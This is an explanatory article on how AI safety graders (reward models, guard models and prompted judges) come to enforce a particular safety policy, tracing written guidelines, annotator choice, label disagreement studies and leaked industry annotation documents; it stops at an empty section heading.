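# Whose safety policy does a trained AI grader enforce?

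## What a safety grader is and where its policy can come from

A safety grader is a model that judges whether another AI model's output is safe. Developers of chatbots and other language models (systems that generate text in reply to a prompt) train new models on a grader's scores and use the grader to filter deployed models' replies and evaluate finished models. Most graders learn from labels, which are verdicts that people or other models have given on example outputs. A safety policy is the set of rules about which outputs are acceptable. In reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by rewarding some of its outputs, "policy" also refers to the model being trained, which is an unrelated meaning.

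Developers need graders because people cannot read everything a model writes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues noted that a reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that paying a person to judge all of it would be prohibitively expensive. They asked people about a small sample, trained a second model to predict the answers, and used that model to judge the rest. In their video games and simulated robots, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. Developers of chatbots now do the same with text. When the second model mispredicts what a person would have answered, the error recurs wherever similar output comes up.

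### Reward models, guard models and prompted judges

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, higher for a better response. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training models from human feedback, Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with one extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a score. Annotators, the people who label the examples, usually pick the better of two responses to the same prompt instead of scoring each one. Christiano and colleagues found that, in some domains, this was easier for people than giving an absolute number.

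A formula called the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects the picks to the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B)

A and B are the two responses. P(A preferred to B) is the probability that an annotator picks A. Score A and score B are the numbers the reward model gives the two responses. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) with e ≈ 2.718, turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. The probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal, about 0.88 if A leads by 2 points, and about 0.12 if A trails by 2.

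The formula assumes that each response has some positive strength and that A's chance of winning is its share of the total, strength A / (strength A + strength B). Writing each strength as e raised to the score, then dividing top and bottom by e^(score A), gives the sigmoid. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings also gives the odds of a win.

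Training uses the formula to work out unknown scores from the annotators' known choices. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The training program adjusts the reward model until the average penalty is low.

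The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. A score of zero therefore does not mark the border between safe and unsafe, and when both responses in a pair are dangerous, the less dangerous one still gets the higher score. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no safety judgment from a reward model has to choose a cutoff.

The formula also simplifies how people judge; Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Christiano and colleagues adjusted it by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. They counted a tie as half a vote for each side and left out pairs that the person could not compare. In a safety task, the omitted pairs could include some that the rules don't settle.

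A guard model returns a label, while a reward model returns a score. Its input is a user's message, alone or with the chatbot's response. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) prints a typical template: a list of unsafe categories, then the conversation, then an instruction to assess only the last message. The first line of the output must be "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. For responses, Qwen3Guard adds a line on whether the chatbot refused the request. Of the current guard models that *TRACE* (2026) describes, some also explain their verdicts, and four can sort prompts into categories that the user defines.

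The third kind, the prompted judge, is a general language model that has not been trained for grading. It takes instructions and the content to be graded, and returns a verdict in words, often with reasons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a well-known example, in which the model must judge two assistants' answers impartially, ignore their order and length, explain itself briefly and end with a letter for the winner. For a safety task, a developer replaces the list of good qualities in the instructions with a written policy.

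Some graders combine features of the last two kinds. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained for classification, like a guard model, but that takes the policy as input, like a prompted judge. An operator can therefore change the policy without retraining the model. However, OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that reasoning through a policy takes time and computing power. Internally, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select content for a larger model to check against the written policy, so content that the small classifiers miss is never checked against it.

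### Written, applied and learned policies

The written policy is the set of rules as stated in the documents. Some developers publish theirs, including OpenAI, whose *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Annotators, though, work from annotation guidelines, which may differ from anything the developer has published and may be very short. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors one or two sentences of guidance per task, and the contractors took three to five seconds over an average comparison. Guidance that short may be enough for judging a backflip, but it would leave many questions about hateful speech unanswered.

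The applied policy is the rule that annotators' labels follow in practice. It is unwritten, so outsiders can only infer it from the labels. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, define an individual annotator's policy as the implicit rules that person uses to label data. These rules don't come only from the guidelines. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions, cultural context, time pressure and possible ambiguity. Better-written guidelines would narrow the gap between the written and the applied policy, but probably not close it. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, argue that principles inevitably conflict or fail to decide a case, so annotators always keep some latitude, which the paper calls discretion.

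The learned policy is the rule that the grader's verdicts follow. For a traditional classifier, developers label thousands of examples under a policy and train on the examples alone, so the classifier, in OpenAI's words, "never actually sees the safety policy". It learns whatever distinguishes the unsafe examples from the safe ones. The learned policy therefore approximates the applied policy, which was already an interpretation of the written one.

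The three can differ even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the guidelines forbid responses that promote hatred. Annotators who work quickly see an exchange with a vile message from the user and a harmless reply, and many of them mark it unsafe. They are labelling the whole conversation, but the guideline author wanted a label for the response alone. In the resulting data, exchanges that contain hateful words tend to be labelled unsafe, whoever wrote the words, and the grader learns that pattern because it is simple and predicts the labels well. Later a chatbot answers a racist remark with a firm rebuttal, and the grader marks the rebuttal unsafe. The grader now enforces a rule that nobody involved holds. The guideline author would have passed the rebuttal, and quite possibly the annotators would have too, but they had few rebuttals to look at.

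A prompted judge may involve no labels, so the written policy goes straight into the grader. There is still a gap between the written policy and the applied one, because the general model's earlier training determines what "promote hatred" covers. Models can also replace human annotators. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, a model picks the better of two responses, and the developers train a reward model on those picks. The applied policy is then the rule that the first model's choices follow, which is no more visible than the rule a human annotator follows.

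### The chatbot that changes the subject

A user makes a hateful remark about a group of people. The chatbot asks whether the user would like to talk about something else, without agreeing or objecting. The guidelines forbid hateful content in responses but contain nothing about changing the subject. Is the response safe?

Oesterling and colleagues found this case in a public set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Some annotators had labelled such replies unsafe because letting the remark pass looked to them like accepting it, while the expert's label was "safe". Oesterling and colleagues call the policy ambiguous and grant that the annotators' view has merit, without siding with either label.

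The questions that the annotators answered help to explain the split. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the conversations, lists questions on harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and the endorsement of brands or people. None is about whether a reply adequately answered a hateful remark. The closest is the political question, which covers "engaging in or downplaying any controversial topic", and an annotator could stretch "downplaying" to include changing the subject. It was also not obvious whether the label applied to the whole conversation or only the last turn, because the paper words its questions as being about the conversation, while the annotators' screen highlighted the last turn for assessment.

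Experts have taken both sides on whether changing the subject is a safe reply to a harmful message. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) used it as a safety feature. When a classifier flagged a message, one version of the chatbot replied, "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) described the "yea-sayer effect", in which a system agrees with a harmful remark or replies to it unsatisfactorily. Its example is a chatbot that goes along with a sexist complaint, so a change of subject is a borderline case, and the paper adds that the effect may depend on cultural norms. It also points out that a reply can be harmless by itself but unsafe as an answer to what came before, so a developer who shows the grader only the reply has already partly decided the outcome. More recent work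 has not settled the question. According to *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026), people can judge refusal, redirection and confrontation differently even when all three answer the same hostile message.

At least six people or organisations could decide what the grader does with this reply:

- The guideline author can add a sentence, such as "changing the subject is safe unless the reply also agrees with the remark". Everyone further along can then read the decision and dispute it.
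- The data vendor, the company that recruits and manages the annotators, may be the first to hear the question. A supervisor can answer it in a training session or a short message, and the developer may never learn of the answer.
- The annotator, if no answer comes, still has to choose a label, and does so by their own sense of what a decent reply would be.
- The adjudicator, the person who settles disputed labels, can rule on the case. The ruling may become a gold label, one that the developer treats as correct and uses to check other annotators.
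- The maker of the base model, the language model that developers train into a grader, may have decided it long before. If the labels include few changes of subject, the verdict depends largely on what the base model learned earlier about hateful conversations.
- The engineer who sets the threshold decides what happens to a doubtful output. If the grader puts the probability that the reply is unsafe at 0.4, a cutoff of 0.5 lets it through and a cutoff of 0.3 blocks it.

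Qwen3Guard offers two modes for that last decision. Strict mode counts "controversial" content as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe, so two companies with the same grader can treat the same reply in opposite ways. A threshold applies to every kind of output, however, so an engineer who lowers it to catch changes of subject also blocks everything else that scored 0.4, including kinds of output that the guideline author expressly allowed.

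One organisation can hold several of these positions. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team wrote the policy, supplied the base model and had other Qwen models vote to produce many of the labels, with a small set of human labels as the reference. Even if none of the six addresses how to grade a chatbot that changes the subject, the grader will still return a verdict each time it happens.

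To make a grader, a developer first writes the rules that annotators follow, chooses the annotators and resolves their disagreements into one label per example. The developer then builds the grader from the labels, the written policy and a base model, and uses its scores to train other models. Somebody also has to record where the policy came from and test which policy the grader enforces. Both are needed for the last decision, which is what to carry over to the next generation of graders.

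## Writing the rules that annotators follow

Whoever writes annotation guidelines must first decide whether annotators should give their own opinions or all apply one belief set out in the guidelines. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

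What a disagreement between annotators means depends on whether they were asked for their own views or told to apply a rule. If they gave their own views, both may be right, and the developer can't easily tell a real difference of belief from a mistake. If they were applying a rule, either one of them misapplied it or the rule was inadequate, and the developer has something to fix. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset creators never choose between these approaches, so their labels neither properly represent the range of opinion nor encode a consistent policy.

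To show the difference, they randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question and guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
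| Control | The prescriptive question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that annotators agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. The descriptive group's figures imply that its annotators would agree about 67% of the time by chance, because they gave one of the two labels far more often than the other. Their actual agreement, 73.9%, is only slightly higher.

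Members of the control group had a definition and a question about criteria, so they were nominally applying a rule. Yet they agreed with one another no more than the people who gave personal opinions did, and they disagreed about much the same posts. A short definition seems to leave annotators using their own judgment while the developer believes they are using the policy.

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement over 200 tweets, but kappa measures only whether annotators agree with each other. Twenty people who all misread a sentence the same way would have a kappa of 1. Röttger and colleagues accept that no guidelines cover every case, and they recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work.

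### Asking about facts or about violations

The wording of the question affects the labels even when the rule is fixed. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared two questions that should give the same answer. The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and comment guidelines for an online forum. Each rule listed three forbidden features. A comment broke the forum's rule if it was negative about a characteristic such as race or religion, was threatening, or used obscene language.

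Some participants never saw the rule. They said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. Other participants read the rule, decided whether the item violated it, and then picked the features that justified their decision. Each rule had 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people from each group judged each one, for a total of 40,000 judgments per group for each rule.

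The questions about features produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. For meals, the two questions gave significantly different results on 37.8% of items, and on up to 63% of the items that people found hard to agree on.

Part of the gap could be arithmetic. If someone has a 20% chance of saying yes to each of three borderline features, independently, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared in the answers about single features. For 11 of the 12 features, people were less likely to see the feature when they were judging a violation.

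Balagopalan and colleagues tested other explanations. Telling the first group what the judgment was for (whether clothes suited an office, for instance) did not close the gap. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the reasons before the verdict. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer would amount to a false accusation.

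The difference carried over into trained models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against new judgments of violation. The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people saw none. On average, accuracy fell by as much as it did when 20 to 40% of the training labels were corrupted, or when 50 to 95% of the data was thrown away. The results for comments varied more between training runs, and some of the differences between classifiers were not statistically significant.

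Many safety questionnaires could have the same flaw. If annotators tick boxes for slurs, sexual content and medical advice, and software labels a reply "unsafe" when any box is ticked, nobody has judged whether the reply broke the policy. The grader may then be stricter than the people who wrote the policy or the people who applied it. It is hard to predict from this experiment how much stricter it would be. Forum comments are the closest of the four settings to chatbot replies, and only 3.5% of them got significantly different results, though this rose to about 10% when the feature group had been told the purpose. People may also give a chatbot less benefit of the doubt than they would give a person.

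The two studies use the word "descriptive" differently. Balagopalan and colleagues apply it to any question about what an item contains, so they count even Röttger's prescriptive annotation as descriptive. A guideline author therefore has to decide whose standard annotators should apply and, separately, whether to ask them for a verdict or for the facts behind one.

### From intuition to written rules

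In an early chatbot project in 2022, Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, use their own intuitions about what was harmful. This approach could draw on many people's sense of harm, but nobody could look up the resulting policy. That same year, OpenAI described the written labelling instructions it gave contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People could read and criticise those instructions, but annotators with written instructions still have to use judgment. In later safety work at OpenAI, for example, some annotators favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country.

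Both companies have since moved towards written policies. Anthropic replaced crowdworkers' judgments of harm with Constitutional AI, which gives the model that compares outputs a list of principles. The principles still leave room for interpretation. One is to choose outputs that "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which Oesterling and colleagues use as an example of wording that nobody can clarify without deciding whose understanding of those values to use. OpenAI now publishes the Model Spec and keeps more detailed policies internally.

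### Leaked guidelines

Much of the public evidence about commercial annotation guidelines comes from documents that leaked or were left open on the internet. After one leak, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called such documents "some of the best documentation out there" on how these systems should behave.

That leak was Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters obtained in August 2025. According to the Reuters story, republished by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, the document ran to more than 200 pages and defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. It allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children.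 It banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics, and its examples of acceptable output included a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

An annotator who had read the ban but not the exception would have marked that paragraph unsafe instead of safe. In guidelines of this length, the exceptions and examples can determine the label in more cases than the main rule does.

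Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the examples about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta had removed them. If the examples were inconsistent with Meta's policies, the company had two conflicting written policies, and the people who trained its models were working from the one it later disowned. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about, and the company declined to release the updated document.

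In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025), a US senator who chairs a subcommittee on crime, asked for much of the missing history. He demanded every version of the standards and said the subcommittee intended to learn who had approved the policies and how long they had been in effect. Nobody outside Meta has shown which labels annotators produced under the disputed passages, or whether any grader learned from them, and even complete answers to the letter would not settle those questions.

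It isn't clear whose policy leaked from Surge AI, a data vendor. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes "Updated Safety Guidance", an 83-page document for contract workers who train chatbots, which Surge had left open on Google Docs. Inc. names Google and OpenAI among Surge's clients, and Futurism mentions work on Anthropic's Claude, but neither connects the guidance to a particular client or model. Surge replied that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". That doesn't explain why it was updated as late as July 2024, a year before the story, or why it addresses workers who are labelling data.

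The document shows how much policy a vendor's guidelines can contain. Under its rules, a chatbot should refuse to explain "how do I break into an office building?" but may answer "how do people break into office buildings?" in general terms, and it must never give medical advice. Annotators should mark claims about AI taking over the world as unrelated to safety. Reasonable people disagree about each of these decisions, and a developer who bought the finished labels might never see them.

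According to the introduction to the guidance, most of the changes let chatbots do more than before, and workers who mark something unsafe although they personally think it is fine "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". This brings personal opinion back into prescriptive guidelines, but only as a reason for leniency, since the quoted passage has no matching advice for workers who mark something safe but feel uneasy about it. If workers followed this advice, their labels would lean towards "safe" in doubtful cases, and someone who read only the specific rules would not know why.

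In July 2025 Business Insider found another Surge document, a spreadsheet of websites that workers should use or avoid while improving Anthropic's models. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* counts more than 120 approved sites. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*, which excerpts the original story, names Bloomberg and the New England Journal of Medicine among the approved sources, and The New York Times and Reddit among those to avoid. Anthropic said that it had not known about the list and that a vendor had made it "without our involvement". Surge declined to comment on that point.

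If Anthropic's account is right, a vendor wrote rules for Anthropic's training data, and Anthropic found out from a journalist. The rules were a list of sources, not a safety policy, and no one has shown that they changed Claude's behaviour. But a vendor could also write a rule about hateful remarks without the developer knowing.

Press reports also describe projects for Google and Meta in which annotators were told to flag "preachy" answers, ones that lecture the user. Little is public about who wrote those instructions or how the labels were used. Google has commented on a different group, raters employed by the contractor GlobalLogic. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian article in which Google said that raters' verdicts help to measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". That does not rule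 out an indirect effect, since a company that measures preachiness can choose to release the less preachy model.

An instruction about preachiness can also affect safety labels. Suppose a chatbot answers a hateful remark with a rebuttal. The reply is fine under a rule against hatred but may lose points under a rule against preaching. Changing the subject would break neither rule. Training on labels from both rules could therefore favour changing the subject, even if nobody had decided that it was the better reply.

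### Published policies

OpenAI's Model Spec is easier to inspect than any of these documents, but OpenAI wrote it for a different purpose. In its account of the Spec, OpenAI says it is mainly for people (employees, users, researchers and policymakers) and does not cover "every internal policy distinction". Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, which is usually up to three months ahead of how its models currently behave.

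The Spec separates hard rules from defaults, and users and developers can override only the defaults. The policy against abusive language is a default, so a chatbot may insult a user who has asked for a comic roast. An annotator or grader therefore has to see the user's request to apply the policy.

Written rules rely heavily on examples. OpenAI prefers a few short ones close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable, usually with one reply on each side. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from 2024, includes a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The ideal reply lists some, and the non-ideal reply refuses. Answering is acceptable there because the shopkeeper has given a harmless purpose. In Surge's similar question about office buildings, answering is acceptable only because the user has replaced "I" with "people". A burglar could use either wording, so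 neither example removes the risk. A grader that learned from one could also give the wrong verdict on the other.

OpenAI also has a useful test for a rule. One reader should be able to write a reply to a realistic prompt that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. This is close to what Röttger and colleagues measured with kappa, and a guideline author can try it on a few colleagues before paying for any labels.

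Anthropic addresses the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude mainly to the model. In most of the text, Anthropic explains its reasons and asks Claude to use judgment, and only a short list of prohibitions is absolute. That may suit a model that has to deal with situations nobody foresaw, but it would leave annotators far more latitude than Meta's 200 pages or Surge's 83. A developer who wanted consistent labels would still have to write something more specific.

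Published policies also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The August update clarified how a chatbot should handle false or unsupported premises, so an annotator who labeled a reply to a conspiracy theory in July may have followed a rule that has since changed.

None of these documents has the force of law. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* put the text in the public domain in February 2025, which lets anyone copy it into a grader but does not oblige OpenAI to follow it. Some passages are public commitments, and a company that breaks them or misdescribes its safeguards may face legal trouble. In his letter, Hawley asks whether Meta misled the public or regulators, a question that arises only because Meta's internal standards differed from its stated policies. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor,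 told Reuters that a platform that generates troubling content is in a different position from one that lets users post it, and that "legally we don't have the answers yet". Governments may also regulate the guidelines themselves, as China has begun to do with a draft standard, CNCERT/CC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*.

### Rewriting a vague rule

The rule "Responses must not promote hatred" does not settle the case of the chatbot that answers a hateful remark by changing the subject. A more usable version might read:

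1. Read the whole conversation, but judge only the chatbot's last reply.
2. The reply violates this rule if it demeans people for their race, religion, sex, disability or another protected characteristic, or if it agrees with, praises or adds to a user's remark that does so.
3. Changing the subject is not a violation. Silence about the remark does not count as agreement, but words such as "fair point" do.
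4. A follow-up question is not a violation unless it invites the user to say more against the group.
5. If the user threatens to hurt someone, apply the rule on violence as well.
6. Decide whether the reply violates the rule, then record the number of the sentence that decided it. If none does, choose "rule unclear".

The first sentence is for annotators who would otherwise label the user's words. The fourth is there because Oesterling and colleagues also found that some annotators marked follow-up questions on harmful topics unsafe, while the experts labeled them safe and the policy did not clearly cover them. The last asks for a verdict before the reasons, in line with Balagopalan's results, and it also records which guideline the annotator relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't note this, so nobody can later trace a label back to a rule.

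Examples near the border should accompany the text. In each of these, the user has just made a demeaning remark about immigrants.

| Chatbot's reply | Label | Deciding sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want to talk about something else?" | Safe | 3 |
| "Fair point. Seen any good films lately?" | Unsafe | 3 |
| "What else is wrong with them?" | Unsafe | 4 |
| "That isn't true, and it's unfair to them." | Safe | 2 |
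| "What makes you think that?" | Rule unclear | None |

The final reply could be a challenge or an invitation to continue, and the guideline author would have to decide how to treat it once annotators started sending such cases back. The rewrite also covers only demeaning remarks. In one conversation that Oesterling and colleagues discuss, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responds warmly about the wonders of nature before asking, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennial annotators tended to find this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. A guideline author could reasonably let a chatbot ignore an insult but require it to correct a factual error, which would need a separate rule.

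The value choice is in sentence 3, which makes the chatbot responsible for what it adds to a conversation but not for what it lets pass. An author who thinks that letting such remarks pass makes them more acceptable could write the opposite: "Changing the subject is a violation unless the reply first makes clear that the chatbot does not share the view." That sentence is equally precise, and annotators might apply it as consistently, so a high kappa would be no reason to prefer either version. If users take silence for acceptance, the first version harms the people whom the remark demeans. The second gives users more rebukes, some of them undeserved, because a chatbot will sometimes mistake a quotation or a clumsy question for hatred.

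For a reward model, the author also has to tell annotators how to choose when both replies in a pair are safe, which will often happen. Otherwise, annotators who dislike a change of subject can pick the rebuttal every time, and the reward model will learn to score changes of subject lower even though sentence 3 allows them. To prevent this, the author can add: "When both replies are safe, choose the more helpful one, and do not prefer a rebuttal just because it is a rebuttal."

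## Choosing the annotators

Two groups of people can read the same guidelines and produce different labels. By choosing whom to hire, a developer therefore settles part of the applied policy, often while thinking mainly about cost and speed.

Annotators' country and language affect which references they catch. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, studied labels from the United States and India. The South Asian annotators were almost all in India, and the women among them marked chatbot replies unsafe more often than White annotators did. These women may have lacked the cultural context for some of the conversations on which they disagreed most with everyone else. Americans who write guidelines are unlikely to explain a reference that seems obvious to them.

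Pay and platform affect who applies. Two recent research projects, DIVE and PluriHarms, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. PluriHarms paid $15 an hour, and DIVE paid about $36 an hour ($22.50 for a session that averaged 37 minutes). Neither tested whether a different rate would have attracted people with different views, so we can only guess how pay affects safety labels.

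A data vendor may make all these choices for the developer. The vendor may also set the entrance test, which selects for a policy more directly than any of the other choices, because candidates pass by agreeing with someone else's judgments.

### Screening for agreement

The best-documented test for selecting annotators is still the one for InstructGPT (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI's researchers had flagged and ranked the same material, and set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own answers. They also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech, because OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic traits.

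A test like this can't distinguish a careless candidate from a careful one with a different standard. Suppose the researchers thought it safe for a chatbot to change the subject after a hateful remark. A candidate who consistently marked such replies unsafe would lose points each time, just like someone clicking at random. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants annotators to apply its own policy. But high agreement among the people who pass is partly a result of the test, so the developer can't cite it as evidence that the policy is widely shared.

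The screening may have mattered less than its design suggests. OpenAI also hired unscreened contractors from the same vendors, and they preferred InstructGPT's outputs about as often as the screened contractors did. They also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 73% for the screened group. But both groups were judging the overall quality of replies, and people who agree on which reply is more useful could still disagree about hateful speech.

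### Who labels safety data now

Public accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe annotation by small expert teams, large contract workforces and, increasingly, models. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guard models, relied on 12 annotators, who produced 86,736 labels, at least three per item. That averages over 7,000 labels per person, so one annotator's unusual reading of a rule could affect thousands of examples. The annotators agreed about 74% of the time. They also judged whole conversations, and when a majority voted "unsafe", a jury of language models decided whether the chatbot's response was harmful or only the user's message was.

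*Evaluating Agent Safety and Tool-Use Behavior Across 24,000+ Supervised Conversations*, an undated case study by the data vendor Turing, describes "trained safety annotators and reviewers" who worked for an unnamed client. The client wanted data that would support safety training without revealing "sensitive policy thresholds". If a vendor keeps both the client's identity and the thresholds confidential, outsiders can't check whether it trained its annotators to apply the client's policy or something close to it.

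Researchers document their annotators much better, so most of what is known about how annotators' backgrounds affect safety labels comes from research datasets.

### The DICES annotators

DICES is the most widely used of these datasets and the source of the chatbot that changes the subject. Aroyo and colleagues drew its two sets from a collection of conversations of up to five turns with a Google chatbot. For the larger set, 173 people in the US and India labelled 990 conversations. Each person labelled only some of the conversations, and each conversation got 60 to 70 sets of answers. For the smaller set, 123 people in the US each labelled all 350 conversations. Most annotation projects use only three to five people per item.

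Later papers report different numbers of annotators for the smaller set because researchers excluded different people. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, removed fewer annotators than the dataset's creators did, and Oesterling's team removed none.

| Annotators counted | People excluded | Count used by |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | None | Oesterling and colleagues |
| 112 | 11 who disagreed with the majority on over 80% of conversations | Movva and colleagues |
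| 104 | 19 for low-quality work, such as suspiciously fast answers or one label for everything | Aroyo and colleagues |

The exclusions reduced the group from 123 people (61 men and 62 women) to 104 (47 men and 57 women). Of the 19 people removed, 14 were men and none were Latine. There may have been good reasons for every removal, but somebody who marks every conversation safe could be lazy or could sincerely hold a very permissive standard. The rule that left 112 people is more likely to exclude sincere annotators because it removes people for disagreeing with the majority, although several of the 11 it removed had also given nearly every conversation the same label.

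The smaller DICES set has 43,050 rows, one for each combination of 350 conversations and 123 people. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) describe DICES as containing 43,050 samples, which could make a reader think it covers far more conversations than it does.

Aroyo's team counted a person's verdict as "unsafe" if that person answered yes to any of the 16 safety questions. About 60% of the 104 annotators' verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Their majority verdict differed from that of Google's in-house safety experts on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. A developer who replaced the experts with the crowd would get a much more lenient grader, whatever the crowd's demographic make-up.

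### Agreement within and between groups

If a demographic group shares a view of safety, its members should agree with one another more than they agree with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, turned this into a measure, as part of a method they later named GRASP:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between members and outsiders

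Both kinds of agreement correct for chance, much as Fleiss' kappa does. An index of 1 means that membership makes no difference. Above 1, the group is more cohesive than its surroundings. Below 1, members agree more with outsiders than with each other, so the category does a poor job of describing a shared view. These are some of the results for the 104 annotators:

| Group | People | Agreement within | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
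|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| All White annotators | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White annotators as a whole appear to lack cohesion, but White men were the most cohesive group by this measure. They chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Analyzing race alone or gender alone would not have shown this.

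The researchers tested whether such numbers could arise by chance by repeatedly shuffling the demographic profiles among the annotators and recalculating the index. They also corrected for having run many tests, since some will look significant by luck. After that correction, only the index for White men remained significant, and it was based on nine people. No age group or gender stood out by itself. Prabhakaran and colleagues concluded that age, gender and race, taken separately, have "little-to-no effect" on annotators' behaviour. They advised recruiters to prioritise diversity of race and gender together over diversity of age.

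Other analyses of DICES find that age does matter. Homan and colleagues fitted a multilevel model to 101,286 verdicts from both parts of the dataset. The model predicts each verdict from the annotator's traits, with separate adjustments for the individual annotator and the conversation, so that a few strict people or shocking conversations aren't mistaken for a group effect. Younger annotators were more likely to say unsafe. One sentence in the paper's results states the opposite, but its coefficients and discussion both show the effect described here. *Learning Who Disagrees* (2026) also found that race and age were the most influential traits.

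Most of this conflict probably arises because the two analyses measure different things. The association index measures whether people in a group agree about which conversations are unsafe, and the multilevel model measures how often they label conversations unsafe. Gen Z annotators could be stricter on average and still disagree widely among themselves about which conversations are unsafe. The average matters more to someone recruiting annotators, because it shifts the labels.

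The multilevel model also estimated effects for combinations of traits. East Asian women, for example, were less likely than White annotators to rate content unsafe. But the model predicted verdicts about as well without these combinations, and some of its most striking estimates are very uncertain. The dataset had only ten Indigenous annotators, and those with no education beyond high school were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White annotators to report unsafe content, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 15.71.

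### One reply, two majorities

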